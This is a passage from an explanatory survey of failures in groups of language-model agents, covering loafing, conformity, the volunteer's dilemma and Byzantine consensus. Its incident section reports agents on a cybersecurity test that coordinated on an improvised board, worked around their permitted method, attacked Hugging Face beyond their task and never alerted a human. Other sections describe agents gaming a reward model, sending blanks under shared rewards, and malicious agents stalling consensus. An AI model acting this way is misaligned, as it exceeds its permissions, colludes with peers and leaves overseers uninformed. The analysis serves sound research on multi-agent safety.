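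This prompt simply announced that the agents agreed, whereas live agents would each post a verdict. Zhu and colleagues had found that one summarising sentence produced less conformity than separate votes, so live peers might have a stronger effect. The use of text is a smaller problem, since live messages are text too.

The peers in the experiment are always wrong, which is a bigger problem for the paper's practical advice. Shehata and Li conclude that for GPT-5.4, a stage with three or five reviewers lowers accuracy more than a stage with one. But real reviewers are often right, and the experiment doesn't measure how much they would help when they are.

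The silent peer partly separates loafing from conformity. Adding one silent peer changed accuracy by at most 0.04 in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, so most of the later fall in accuracy looks like conformity. But going from one peer to two added both another peer and a claim of agreement. A better control would also test two, three and five silent peers. If the model cited fewer facts as the number of silent peers grew, that would be loafing, because the model would have no answer to follow.

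Another useful test would be to give a model peers who agree on the right answer. A model that relies on them would still score well, so the researcher would have to detect the loafing from its reasoning, which would cite fewer of the linked facts than when the model works alone. The test would therefore need a puzzle for which the model normally writes out its reasoning.

The exception among the nine is the result that looks most like loafing. On Multi-Challenge, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.25 with one silent peer, and to 0.10 when that peer was Claude. Even here, the model may not have been relying on the peer. The puzzle was part of a conversation, and mentioning an auditor might have led the model to continue the conversation instead of solving the puzzle. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

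### An agent that learned to send blanks

Loafing that comes from training is easier to identify. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a planning agent and a reasoning agent that learn to solve maths problems together. The planner sets the next step and comments on the results, while the reasoner is supposed to do the calculations. They take turns until the planner declares the problem finished and the reasoner states the answer. Both run on the same model but have different instructions.

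Zhang and colleagues started from ReMA, an existing reinforcement learning method. The pair of agents attempts each problem many times, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Training then makes the choices in the more successful attempts more likely.

In one example, a planner and a reasoner had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L occurs twice but overlooked the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner gave a blank reply. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the reasoner repeated 2,520. The reasoner could have found the correct answer, 7!/(2!·2!) = 1,260, by counting the letters itself. After Zhang and colleagues changed the training, the planner asked which letters were repeated and the reasoner got the answer right.

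To measure how much each agent contributed, they blocked the model from attending to one step and compared its probabilities for the next step with and without the block. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model gives two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after reading a step, but 0.5 each when it cannot read it. The divergence is

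0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

A step that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores zero.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. Under ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew, so the pair was turning into a single agent. The pair's score on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three of the 500 problems, so any effect on the score is much less clear than the change in influence.

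Influence does not measure usefulness, however. The planner's wrong total in the ELLIPSE example strongly influenced the final answer. A reasoner that carefully checks a correct calculation and confirms it may have little influence, even though the check is worthwhile.

### How a shared reward pays for no work

Suppose a planner solves 70% of problems by itself, and the pair solves 80% when the reasoner contributes. Both agents receive one point for each correct final answer. Over 100 problems, a reasoner that contributes earns about 80 points, and one that sends only blanks earns about 70, or seven eighths as much.

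Working still earns a higher reward on average, but training relies on noisy comparisons between attempts. Suppose an attempt with a blank succeeds 70% of the time and an independent attempt with real work succeeds 80% of the time. The chance that only the blank attempt succeeds is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, and the chance that only the other succeeds is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. When the results differ, the blank attempt is therefore the successful one 37% of the time, and training reinforces the blank.

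*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal, 2026) describes the problem in similar terms. A shared reward pushes the agents in the right direction overall, but each agent's update also depends on the others' luck. That push can disappear if the planner learns to solve 80% of the problems by itself. The reasoner's work then no longer changes the reward, and even a small bias in the training method can determine what the reasoner learns.

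Zhang and colleagues found such a bias in the training objective, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. Suppose two attempts begin the same way and both succeed. In one, the reasoner sends a blank message and the exchange ends after two turns. In the other, it does some work and the exchange takes six. Each turn in the short attempt gets a weight of 1/2, and each turn in the long one gets 1/6. Training therefore reinforces the blank message more strongly than the work, unless the update from the longer attempt was at least three times as large before the division.

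In the first 20 training steps, exchanges with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns. But part of Zhang and colleagues' explanation seems to be wrong. They write that training penalises the shorter of two failed attempts less. Their formula penalises it more, because dividing by a smaller number makes penalties larger as well as rewards. The bias should therefore favour blank replies mainly on problems that the planner can often solve alone.

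### Rewarding influence

Telling the reasoner never to send a blank message raised the MATH500 score only from 74.4% to 75.6%, and the reasoner still had less influence than before training. Zhang and colleagues also tried having a separate model reward each turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to the agents learning to earn that model's reward without solving the problems.

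Their own remedy has three parts. They stopped dividing by the number of turns, and they added a bonus for steps that influence the next one. A single exchange gives an unreliable estimate of influence, so they averaged it over steps with nearly the same meaning in different attempts. (The paper's formula for the bonus has the subtraction the wrong way round for this purpose, and taken literally it would penalise influence.)

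In the third part, Zhang and colleagues let the reasoner discard its earlier work and restart, because the exchanges get longer as it does more, and an early mistake can mislead it later. A restart earns a reward if hiding the old work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

They also trained versions that each lacked one of the three parts. The table averages the scores they report on four maths benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

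| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Pair trained with ReMA | 41.0 |
| Single agent | 46.2 |
| Pair with the full remedy | 50.0 |
| Without restarts | 47.2 |
| Still dividing by the number of turns | 45.0 |
| Without the influence bonus | 43.6 |

The pair beat the single agent only when training included both the influence bonus and the change to the division. Over all seven benchmarks, the full remedy beat the single agent by 2.4 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 3.4 for 7 billion and 4.4 for 14 billion. Part of the gain may come from the extra training examples that Zhang and colleagues made with GPT-4o for the restarts. Some of the benchmarks are also small, and one problem on AIME24 is worth 3.3 points.

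### Credit for each agent's contribution

Another remedy is to reward each agent for the difference it makes to the result. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this idea in multi-agent reinforcement learning to COMA, a method from 2018. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies it to language-model agents by masking one agent's part of a finished run and subtracting the new result from the original. In the example with the planner that solves 70% alone, a reasoner that does its share of the work receives an average reward of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and one that sends blank messages receives zero.

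Measuring each agent's contribution by leaving out one agent at a time can be misleading when agents duplicate each other. If two agents can each solve every problem alone, removing either changes nothing, so both get zero credit even if both did the work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which leaves out one role at a time, acknowledges that its estimates can be biased when contributions interact strongly.

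The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, handles duplication better. It averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could have joined. Each of the two duplicate agents adds everything if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so each gets half the credit. An agent that never adds anything gets zero, a property that *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses to prevent free-riding among candidate answers. But calculating the Shapley value exactly requires the result for every subset of agents. Ten agents have 1,024 subsets, so researchers use approximations.

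A finer method, C3, assigns credit to individual messages by removing or replacing them and estimating how the result would change. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the computation it needs grows with the length of the exchange and the number of messages.

Rewarding agents individually doesn't always improve training. Ben-Gal trained nine agents in a system that used only one agent's output at a time, and they learned faster when rewarded for their individual contributions than when they shared a reward. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tested a system where several agents each describe a region of a medical image and another combines their descriptions. But in that system, rewarding the regional agents separately led to slightly worse reports than a shared reward.

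The paper's explanation is that removing a description gave the combining agent an incomplete set, which it would not receive in normal use. The change in the report then depended partly on how well that agent handled the missing description. A builder who blanks out one agent's messages to see whether that agent is loafing has the same problem. If the result doesn't change, the agent may be contributing nothing, or another agent may have made up for the missing messages.

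## Groups in which no agent acts

A group can often make up for one idle agent because another agent does the missing work, but it fails when every member leaves the same job to the others. In the code-review example, running the test once with a lost reply would be enough, but each reviewer may expect another to do it. If they all do, nobody runs the test. By contrast, an agent that reasons less because peers are present, as in the tests by Shehata and Li, usually still gives an answer.

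### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann described this situation in 1985 as a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n agents decides whether to act, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one agent acts, every agent gains b. Each agent that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If no agent acts, they all get nothing.

An agent that acts always ends up with b − c. An agent that waits gets b if any of the others acts. Let q be the probability that an agent waits, and suppose it is the same for all of them. The other n − 1 agents then all wait with probability q^(n−1), so waiting earns b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If acting paid better than this, every agent would act, and if it paid worse, none would. The agents are in equilibrium when the two are equal:

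b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q^(n−1) = c/b

The probability that nobody acts is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a quarter of what it gains for each agent, the results are:

| Agents | Chance that a given agent acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

Adding agents therefore makes the group less likely to act, because each agent becomes less likely to act and the extra members don't make up for it. Only part of this prediction holds for people. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments find that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but they typically don't find that the group as a whole fails more often. The same was true of Darley and Latané's bystanders.

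The formula assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, independently, and for their own benefit. AI agents may break all three assumptions. Agents that share a thread can see whether someone has already run the test. Agents that work for one organisation may also count the gain to the whole group, which replaces b with nb in the formula. The chance that none of ten agents acts then falls from 21% to under 2%.

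Copies of one model can do worse, because they may not choose independently. If ten copies each act 14% of the time but all make the same choice each time, the job stays undone 86% of the time.

The game has other equilibria, in which one particular agent acts and the rest wait. No agent would gain by changing its choice, and no two agents do the same job. But identical agents have no way of knowing which of them should act.

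Direct tests on language-model agents are scarce. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the volunteer's dilemma and five other games. The researchers told one model at a time what it had supposedly promised and what the other players had promised, then let it choose in private. Across all the games, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases. In games with only two actions, such as volunteering or not, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise.

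This suggests that a group can fail to act even after its members have agreed to. If three reviewers all promise to run the test, each can save the effort by relying on the other two. If each independently drops out 70% of the time, nobody runs the test in about a third of cases. But the measured rate also includes agents that had promised to stay out and stepped in because nobody else had volunteered, so it doesn't show how often a group would end up with no volunteer.

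*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 24 games, including this one. Among the better-known models, behaviour scores on the game ranged from 76 for Mistral Large 3 to 90 for Gemini 3 Pro. These are composite scores, so they also don't show how often nobody volunteered. It is therefore still unclear whether Diekmann's formula describes AI agents.

### Contributions that ignore the risk

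*Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes an extension of the dilemma to jobs that need more than one volunteer. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested agents on a related game, the collective-risk dilemma.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units, all the players lose their remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

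A group that meets the target exactly leaves each player with 20 units. A group that contributes nothing leaves each with 40(1 − p) on average. The target is therefore worth reaching only if p is above one half. But a player whose partners contribute nothing should also contribute nothing, since one player's 40 units can't reach the target alone. A group can therefore keep contributing nothing even when the risk p is 90%.

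Huynh and colleagues had six copies of one model play ten games at each of 11 levels of risk, from zero to certainty. The table gives the average contribution per player. "Own payoff only" means that the agents were prompted to care only about their own final cash.

| Model | Risk of 10% or 90% | No risk | No risk, own payoff only | Games that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
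| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Four models contributed close to an equal share at every risk level above zero. When people played by the same rules in an earlier experiment, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%. Extreme caution could explain why an agent pays the same at 10% as at 90%, since a player who loses the draw is left with nothing. But it can't explain paying when there is no risk, because paying then helps nobody.

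When Huynh and colleagues asked the agents separately which strategy would earn more, three of the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same. Misunderstanding the game therefore does not fully explain the agents' behavior. Telling them to care only about their own payoff stopped most of the pointless contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna began to give much less at 10% risk than at 90%.

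The agents responded more to their partners than to the risk. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five scripted partners who always contributed the same amount. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in contributions, and the risk explained at most 5%. But the responses were often poor. With partners who contributed nothing, Qwen3-235B contributed about 18 units while the target was still theoretically in reach and another 12 after it was out of reach. Some of this waste could come from arithmetic errors, because the prompt listed every contribution but not the running total.

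Some agents gave less when their partners were generous. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units in a group with five Grok 4.20 agents, which gave far more than their share. Giving less was sensible in this game, but it would leave the group short if the generous agents stopped.

### How a habit of cooperating becomes inaction

Contributing 2 units per round looks like cooperation when the risk is high, because it saves the group, but the same habit wastes money when the risk is low. The habit can also end in inaction. Qwen3-235B agents kept contributing 2 units per round until the last round, when almost all of them contributed nothing. Their groups finished with around 108 units and missed the target in 98% of games. After nine rounds these groups had looked reliably cooperative, and each failed group would have succeeded if its members had repeated their previous move in the last round.

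The agents skipped the last round equally often whether or not the group needed their contribution, so skipping depended on the round number. One such agent could make a group of otherwise reliable agents miss the target. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, they reached it in 11 of 30 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 groups still reached the target with a Qwen3-235B agent because they usually contributed slightly more than necessary.

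Something similar could happen in code review. Suppose that five reviewers each run the existing tests and post the result. This is useful for most changes, but when only a new test would reveal the flaw, all five reply quickly and nobody writes that test.

An agent's habit can also come from the software around it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models on two games. In one, four players had to contribute at least 60 units in total, and the prompt filled in a default contribution of 0, 15 or 30, which the model could change. In both games, models were generally more likely to choose a value when the prompt had filled it in. If all four agents keep a default of 15, they reach the target exactly, but if they all keep a default of 0, they contribute nothing.

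Small changes in wording affected how strongly a model followed the default. Inviting it to "select whatever number you prefer" weakened the default's effect, and the same model could follow a default under one wording and ignore it under another. The models made a single decision with reasoning switched off, so agents that reason might change defaults more often. Even so, a builder whose review form starts at "no objection" should check how often agents leave it unchanged.

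### Idle and busy groups

It is harder to tell whether a group is passive outside controlled games. Moltbook, a social network where about 200,000 verified agents could post and comment, had plenty of activity. But Ming Li, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studied the site, told Science News that votes and comments did not change the agents' behaviour and that no consistent leaders emerged. People had often told their agents what to post. An agent that sees a warning on such a site has little reason to act on it, but the agents also share no job that they could neglect. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of weak interaction than of agents leaving work to one another.

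In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat and work towards common goals for eight hours a day. Some agents declared tasks complete without checking whether the result was good. When one agent announced that it was finishing for the day, others did too. Idleness can thus spread through conformity, even if no agent expects another to take over its work.

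Claude Sonnet 4.5 went idle without copying a peer. It had a run of short sessions full of technical problems, repeatedly promised to make progress, and then quit 80 minutes early. The organisers added an automatic reminder for idle agents, and Sonnet needed several reminders before it started working again. An agent working alone might also have given up, so the episode doesn't show that the group caused Sonnet to quit.

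Groups can also stay busy without finishing the job. The Village agents could once ask people to do tasks in the physical world. They began with a scavenger hunt and, within five minutes, had added time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Kozobarich reports that the project grew too complex and failed. She also describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents were supposed to write policy under their own constitution. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. Each addition was reasonable on its own, and no agent was responsible for stopping the planning.

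Conversations without a task can end in silence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), its report on the model's testing, describes open-ended conversations between copies of the model that drifted into mutual thanks and eventually silence. Ratliff's agents, which spent their limited turns on compliments, reached only the first stage. Silence is a reasonable end to a conversation that has no purpose, but it would be passivity if work remained. The Claude conversations had no task, so they don't show whether the same drift occurs when there is work left to do.

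### About 1,200 agents and no report

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many exchanged messages on an improvised board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

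Not all of the remaining 500 agents were objectors. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board as the attack gathered pace joined in. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical.

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human or thought about it. They found three to six that considered alerting a human and none that did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of sending a report, the chance of no reports would have been less than 1 in 100,000. Either each agent's chance was far smaller, or the same circumstances kept all of them silent.

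A few agents objected. One decided that the activity was malicious and took no part. Another avoided rebooting or deleting the company's machines but continued with the attack. Another agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the plan when a peer vetoed the email as manipulative. So an objection could change what another agent did, at least when that agent had asked for consent. No agent is known to have tried to stop the attack as a whole.

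The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read them, which weakens these findings. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors, and the investigators could check only part of their work, so the search may have missed a few attempts to raise the alarm.

### Why they stayed silent

The volunteer's dilemma seems to be a poor explanation. If it applied, each agent would have wanted the attack reported but hoped that another agent would take on the burden. Yet the agents often made sacrifices for one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help their peers. Many of these agents had little computing budget left or thought that their task was already lost, so they were giving up less, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents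 trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. The agents wanted the joint project to succeed, and a report would have ended it.

The reasons agents wrote down also don't fit the idea that each expected another to report. One considered reporting exposed credentials but concluded that this was not its task. Another wondered whether it could notify somebody but noted that there was no user to tell. Others raised problems on the message board, which they treated as the authority. However, only a handful of agents gave these reasons. The vast majority never mentioned reporting, so their transcripts contain no explanation of why they didn't do it.

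Missing instructions could explain some of the failures to report. An agent that thinks reporting is somebody else's job might report if its prompt made it responsible for doing so. But instructions are not always enough. The agents had instructions to use only one specified method on the test, and they discussed that restriction at length while working to get around it.

The lack of an obvious way to report probably mattered too, but it isn't a complete explanation. The agents went to great lengths to communicate with one another, yet they didn't look for a way to report.

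Shared goals explain more. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve by the permitted method, and they were looking for a way to cheat. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for one. The agents who met there were therefore the least likely to object. They could then follow one another's example, and one justified continuing partly by saying that its peers were doing the same.

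Anderson also cites OpenAI's view that training had made the agents more likely to defer to other agents. Developers train some models to work as subagents, which take assignments from a coordinating agent, and the agents on the board took assignments from peers. Such training could explain why they treated the group as an authority, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate these agents' training.

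All these conditions occurred together, so we can't tell from the incident how much each one contributed. An experimenter could separate some of them by showing an agent evidence of misconduct and varying whether it has a clearly marked reporting channel, an explicit duty to report, and a stake in the project. Each version should also vary how many other agents know. If reports become rarer only as that number grows, agents are leaving the reporting to one another. An agent that stays silent even when no other agent knows must have a different reason.

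### Making one agent responsible

Naming one agent to act solves the volunteer's dilemma in theory, because it selects one of the equilibria in which a single agent acts. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) formalizes this idea by defining a decision procedure as free of diffusion if two agents can never both be responsible for the same outcome. A rule that the third of five reviewers must run the payments test meets this standard, but a rule that any of the five may run it does not, because more than one reviewer is responsible if nobody runs it.

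An agent named to do a job may fail while the others wait for it. If it succeeds 90% of the time, naming a deputy that checks and steps in successfully 90% of the time cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1%, provided their failures are independent. The deputy needs to know when to take over, or the two will wait for each other.

The agents in the July incident developed a rule of this kind. They assigned owners to shared files, and only a file's owner could replace it. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

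The same customs sometimes failed. Some agents ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. When a group treats silence as consent, agents that do nothing approve the plan by default. A builder could require a named agent to approve any action that could do serious damage, so that silence blocks it.

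Naming one agent to handle requests can also discourage useful help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied groups of agents that depended on resources owned by other agents and were often too willing to do each other favours. When the prompt told agents to send requests only through an administrator, they stopped asking the owners directly, and cooperation fell. Owners still acted on requests they saw in the shared channel, so the rule stopped agents from asking owners directly more reliably than it stopped owners from helping.

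This is useful evidence that agents follow a stated division of responsibility, but it comes from groups whose agents helped too much. None of these cases compares the same passive group with and without a named agent, so the argument for naming one rests mainly on theory and on anecdotes like the missing file. The named agent also needs real control, which Ratliff's chief executive lacked.

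## Groups that never reach a stable decision

Naming one agent to act works when one agent can do the job alone, such as running a test. But some decisions need several agents to agree, and a group can fail to agree even when every member is working. In the code-review example, all five reviewers found the flaw but kept changing sides over how to fix it until the computing budget ran out.

### Safety and liveness

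Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models, when they built databases that run on several machines at once. The machines have to agree on, say, the order of two payments, even if some of them crash. Such a system needs safety, which means that it never makes a wrong or conflicting decision, and liveness, which means that it eventually makes one. (Safety here is a much narrower idea than in "AI safety".)

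*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal requirements for consensus. Validity requires that a working machine proposed the chosen value. Agreement requires that no two working machines choose different values. Termination requires that every working machine eventually chooses a value. The first two are safety requirements, and termination is a liveness requirement.

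Safety and liveness are each easy to achieve alone. A review team can avoid all bad merges by never merging anything, or always reach a decision by merging everything immediately. A stricter voting rule usually increases safety but reduces liveness. If the five reviewers split three to two, a simple majority rule produces a decision, but their rule requiring four votes does not.

A group can fail to settle in several ways, which need different remedies:

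- It stalls when its members hold on to different positions. More time won't help, but a tie-breaking rule might.
- It switches back and forth when members keep moving without lining up.
- In a message loop, the agents go on replying or calling tools with nothing left to decide, and only a limit will stop them.
- An agreement dissolves when the majority in one round is gone in the next. The group then needs to wait before it acts.

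Agents often keep switching because they move at the same time. If two agents adopt each other's answers at once, they swap answers and still disagree. Agents in the naming game run by Flint Ashery and colleagues nearly always switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch. The pattern broke at the third choice because the model favored M. By the measured rates, two agents that had just swapped letters would match on their next try about 53% of the time. A builder can prevent swaps by having agents answer one after another, but the later agents then see the earlier answers and may follow them.

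### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents can reach a decision when they have no reason to disagree. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on any one of the starting numbers. In every round, each agent posted a number with a short justification, read the others' posts, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents (those trying to agree) ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

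The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. These are the success rates over 600 runs in which every agent was honest:

| Runs | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that malicious agents might be present | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, no such warning | 75.4 |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6 |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3 |

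Most failures were timeouts and stalls. The groups seldom stopped on a bad number, so they were fairly safe but not live.

The agents all saw the same list, so they could have agreed in one round by following a rule such as "take the lowest starting number." Instead, the prompt instructed them to look at what most agents were proposing, which gives no guidance when the proposals are all different.

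Random slips can't explain the timeouts either. If each of 16 agents independently picked the group's favourite number 95% of the time, all 16 would pick it in 44% of rounds, and almost certainly in at least one of 50. So the agents must have stuck to different numbers, switched numbers in ways that kept them from matching, or failed to vote to stop once they agreed.

The warning about malicious agents did harm even though none were present. Without it, groups also reached agreement in half the time. Berdoz and colleagues say the other prompt has no reference to such agents, but the version they print includes an assurance that every agent is honest. The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and a prompt with neither might give a result in between.

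Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. The malicious agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. A single malicious agent made the success rate collapse, again mainly because the groups ran out of time. The malicious agents rarely got a group to settle on a bad number.

The honest agents always had enough votes to end the game by themselves. For example, with one malicious agent among nine, stopping took six votes, and there were eight honest agents. But their prompt contained two contradictory conditions for winning. In one line, all agents had to propose the same number, while in another, only the honest agents had to. An agent that followed the first line would keep waiting for the malicious agent to agree, so some of the collapse may come from the instructions.

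The study covers two small models from one family and one strategy for the malicious agents. It is good evidence that agents who can read messages and write replies don't necessarily reach agreement. The rates it reports probably don't apply to larger models, since the 14-billion-parameter model did much better than the 8-billion one.

### How many faulty agents a group can tolerate

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including telling different participants different things. A classical result says that a procedure can guarantee agreement among N participants, B of them Byzantine, only if

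N ≥ 3B + 1

One faulty participant therefore requires a group of at least four, and two require seven.

Three agents are not enough to guarantee agreement if one of them may lie. Suppose a lead reviewer tells two colleagues either "merge" or "reject", and the colleagues compare notes. The first heard "merge", but the second reports hearing "reject". The first cannot tell whether the lead gave them different instructions or the second is lying. Since the lead may be honest, the first ought to follow it and merge. By the same reasoning, the second, if honest, ought to reject. A lying lead can therefore make two honest colleagues reach opposite decisions.

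Adding a third colleague solves the problem. Each colleague now has three reports of what the lead said, including its own, and goes with the majority. If the lead lied, the three honest colleagues all have the same three reports, so they reach the same result. If one colleague lied, the other two outvote it. The argument that three participants are too few also applies to larger groups, with a third of the group in place of each participant. A bare honest majority is not enough, because liars can tell each half of the group a different story.

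The bound means that a suitable procedure exists, but agents left to their own judgment may not follow one. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether they would, using 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B. The game was similar to the previous one, but the agents saw only the numbers from the last round, gave no justifications and did not vote to stop. Some malicious agents pushed the numbers up and others pushed them down. The group succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number after a fixed number of rounds.

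With 15 honest agents, the bound allows up to seven malicious ones, since the total would be 22 = 3 × 7 + 1. With six, all ten trials failed, and allowing 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10 made no difference. Even with no malicious agents, the groups agreed in only 60–90% of trials.

These games were easier than the one the bound describes, because a malicious agent had to send everyone the same number. But the honest agents lacked a common rule. If they had all taken the median of the full list, they would have agreed after one round, however many malicious agents there were.

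### Discarding the extreme values

Anand and Pappas then gave the groups part of such a rule. Before an agent read the latest numbers, the software removed the highest and lowest ones, as many from each end as there were malicious agents. This filter comes from older algorithms in which each machine averages the remaining numbers, but here each agent still chose its own next number.

Suppose four machines report 10, 12, 13 and 90, and one of them may be faulty. The plain average is 31.25, far above three of the four reports. Dropping the lowest and highest values leaves 12 and 13, which average 12.5.

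If the fourth machine is faulty, the number it reports can change the result only slightly. Reporting 13 or higher gives 12.5. If it reports 10 or lower, its number and the 13 are dropped, leaving an average of 11. Any other report gives a result in between, so the result always stays within the honest machines' range of 10 to 13.

The faulty machine could also report 90 to one machine and 0 to another, so that one moves to 12.5 and the other to 11. Their values are then 1.5 apart, half the initial gap of 3 between the honest machines. Each further round at least halves the gap again, so enough rounds bring the values as close together as needed.

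With language-model agents, the filter restored agreement almost completely. The table gives the percentage of ten trials that succeeded at each temperature setting.

| Temperature | Two malicious, no filter | Two malicious, filter | Four malicious, no filter | Four malicious, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Ten trials are too few to compare neighbouring cells, but the filter clearly helped. It kept working even with more malicious agents than the bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding the bound only means that some attacker could win. Their attacker pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. An attacker whose numbers fell among the honest agents' numbers might get past it.

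The filter also helped when there were no malicious agents, with success rising from 60% to 100% when six numbers were removed from each end of the list. This left only two or three of about 15 numbers, so part of the benefit may come from giving the agents a simpler choice. Showing every agent the same three randomly chosen numbers would test that.

Anand and Pappas also tested a network in which agents heard only from their neighbours. Groups that met the theoretical condition for that network mostly agreed without the filter, and adding it made little difference.

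A filter of this kind makes the agents agree but doesn't ensure that their answer is correct. If the four numbers are temperature readings from a machine that is at 90 degrees, and three of the agents have read the same broken sensor, the filter discards the only correct reading and the group settles on 12.5. The older theory assumes that faults are the exception, but most copies of one model can be wrong at once, and the filter then treats a lone correct answer as faulty.

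### Filtering answers written in words

Most groups don't argue about numbers, and answers like "delete the retry" and "attach an identifier" can't be averaged or sorted to find the extremes. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) has agents judge the answers instead. Each agent gives a score from 0 to 1 to its own answer and to every answer it receives. It discards a set number of the lowest-scored answers, provided they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest.

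An older method had relied on each agent's stated confidence, which a malicious agent can simply make up. Lee and colleagues compared the two on 100 maths problems, using four agents on a stronger model (GPT-4o-mini), two on a weaker one (GPT-3.5-turbo) and one malicious agent that always claimed full confidence. When every agent could read every other, accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | Stronger agents, before → after | Weaker agents, before → after |
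|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 81% → 50% | 23% → 49% |
| Scored by the reader | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% |

Having the reader do the scoring prevented nearly all the damage to the stronger agents. But they did not gain from the exchange, and the weaker agents learned much less from them than under the other method. Like the prompts that made agents more independent, this method made agents less likely to accept good answers as well as bad ones.

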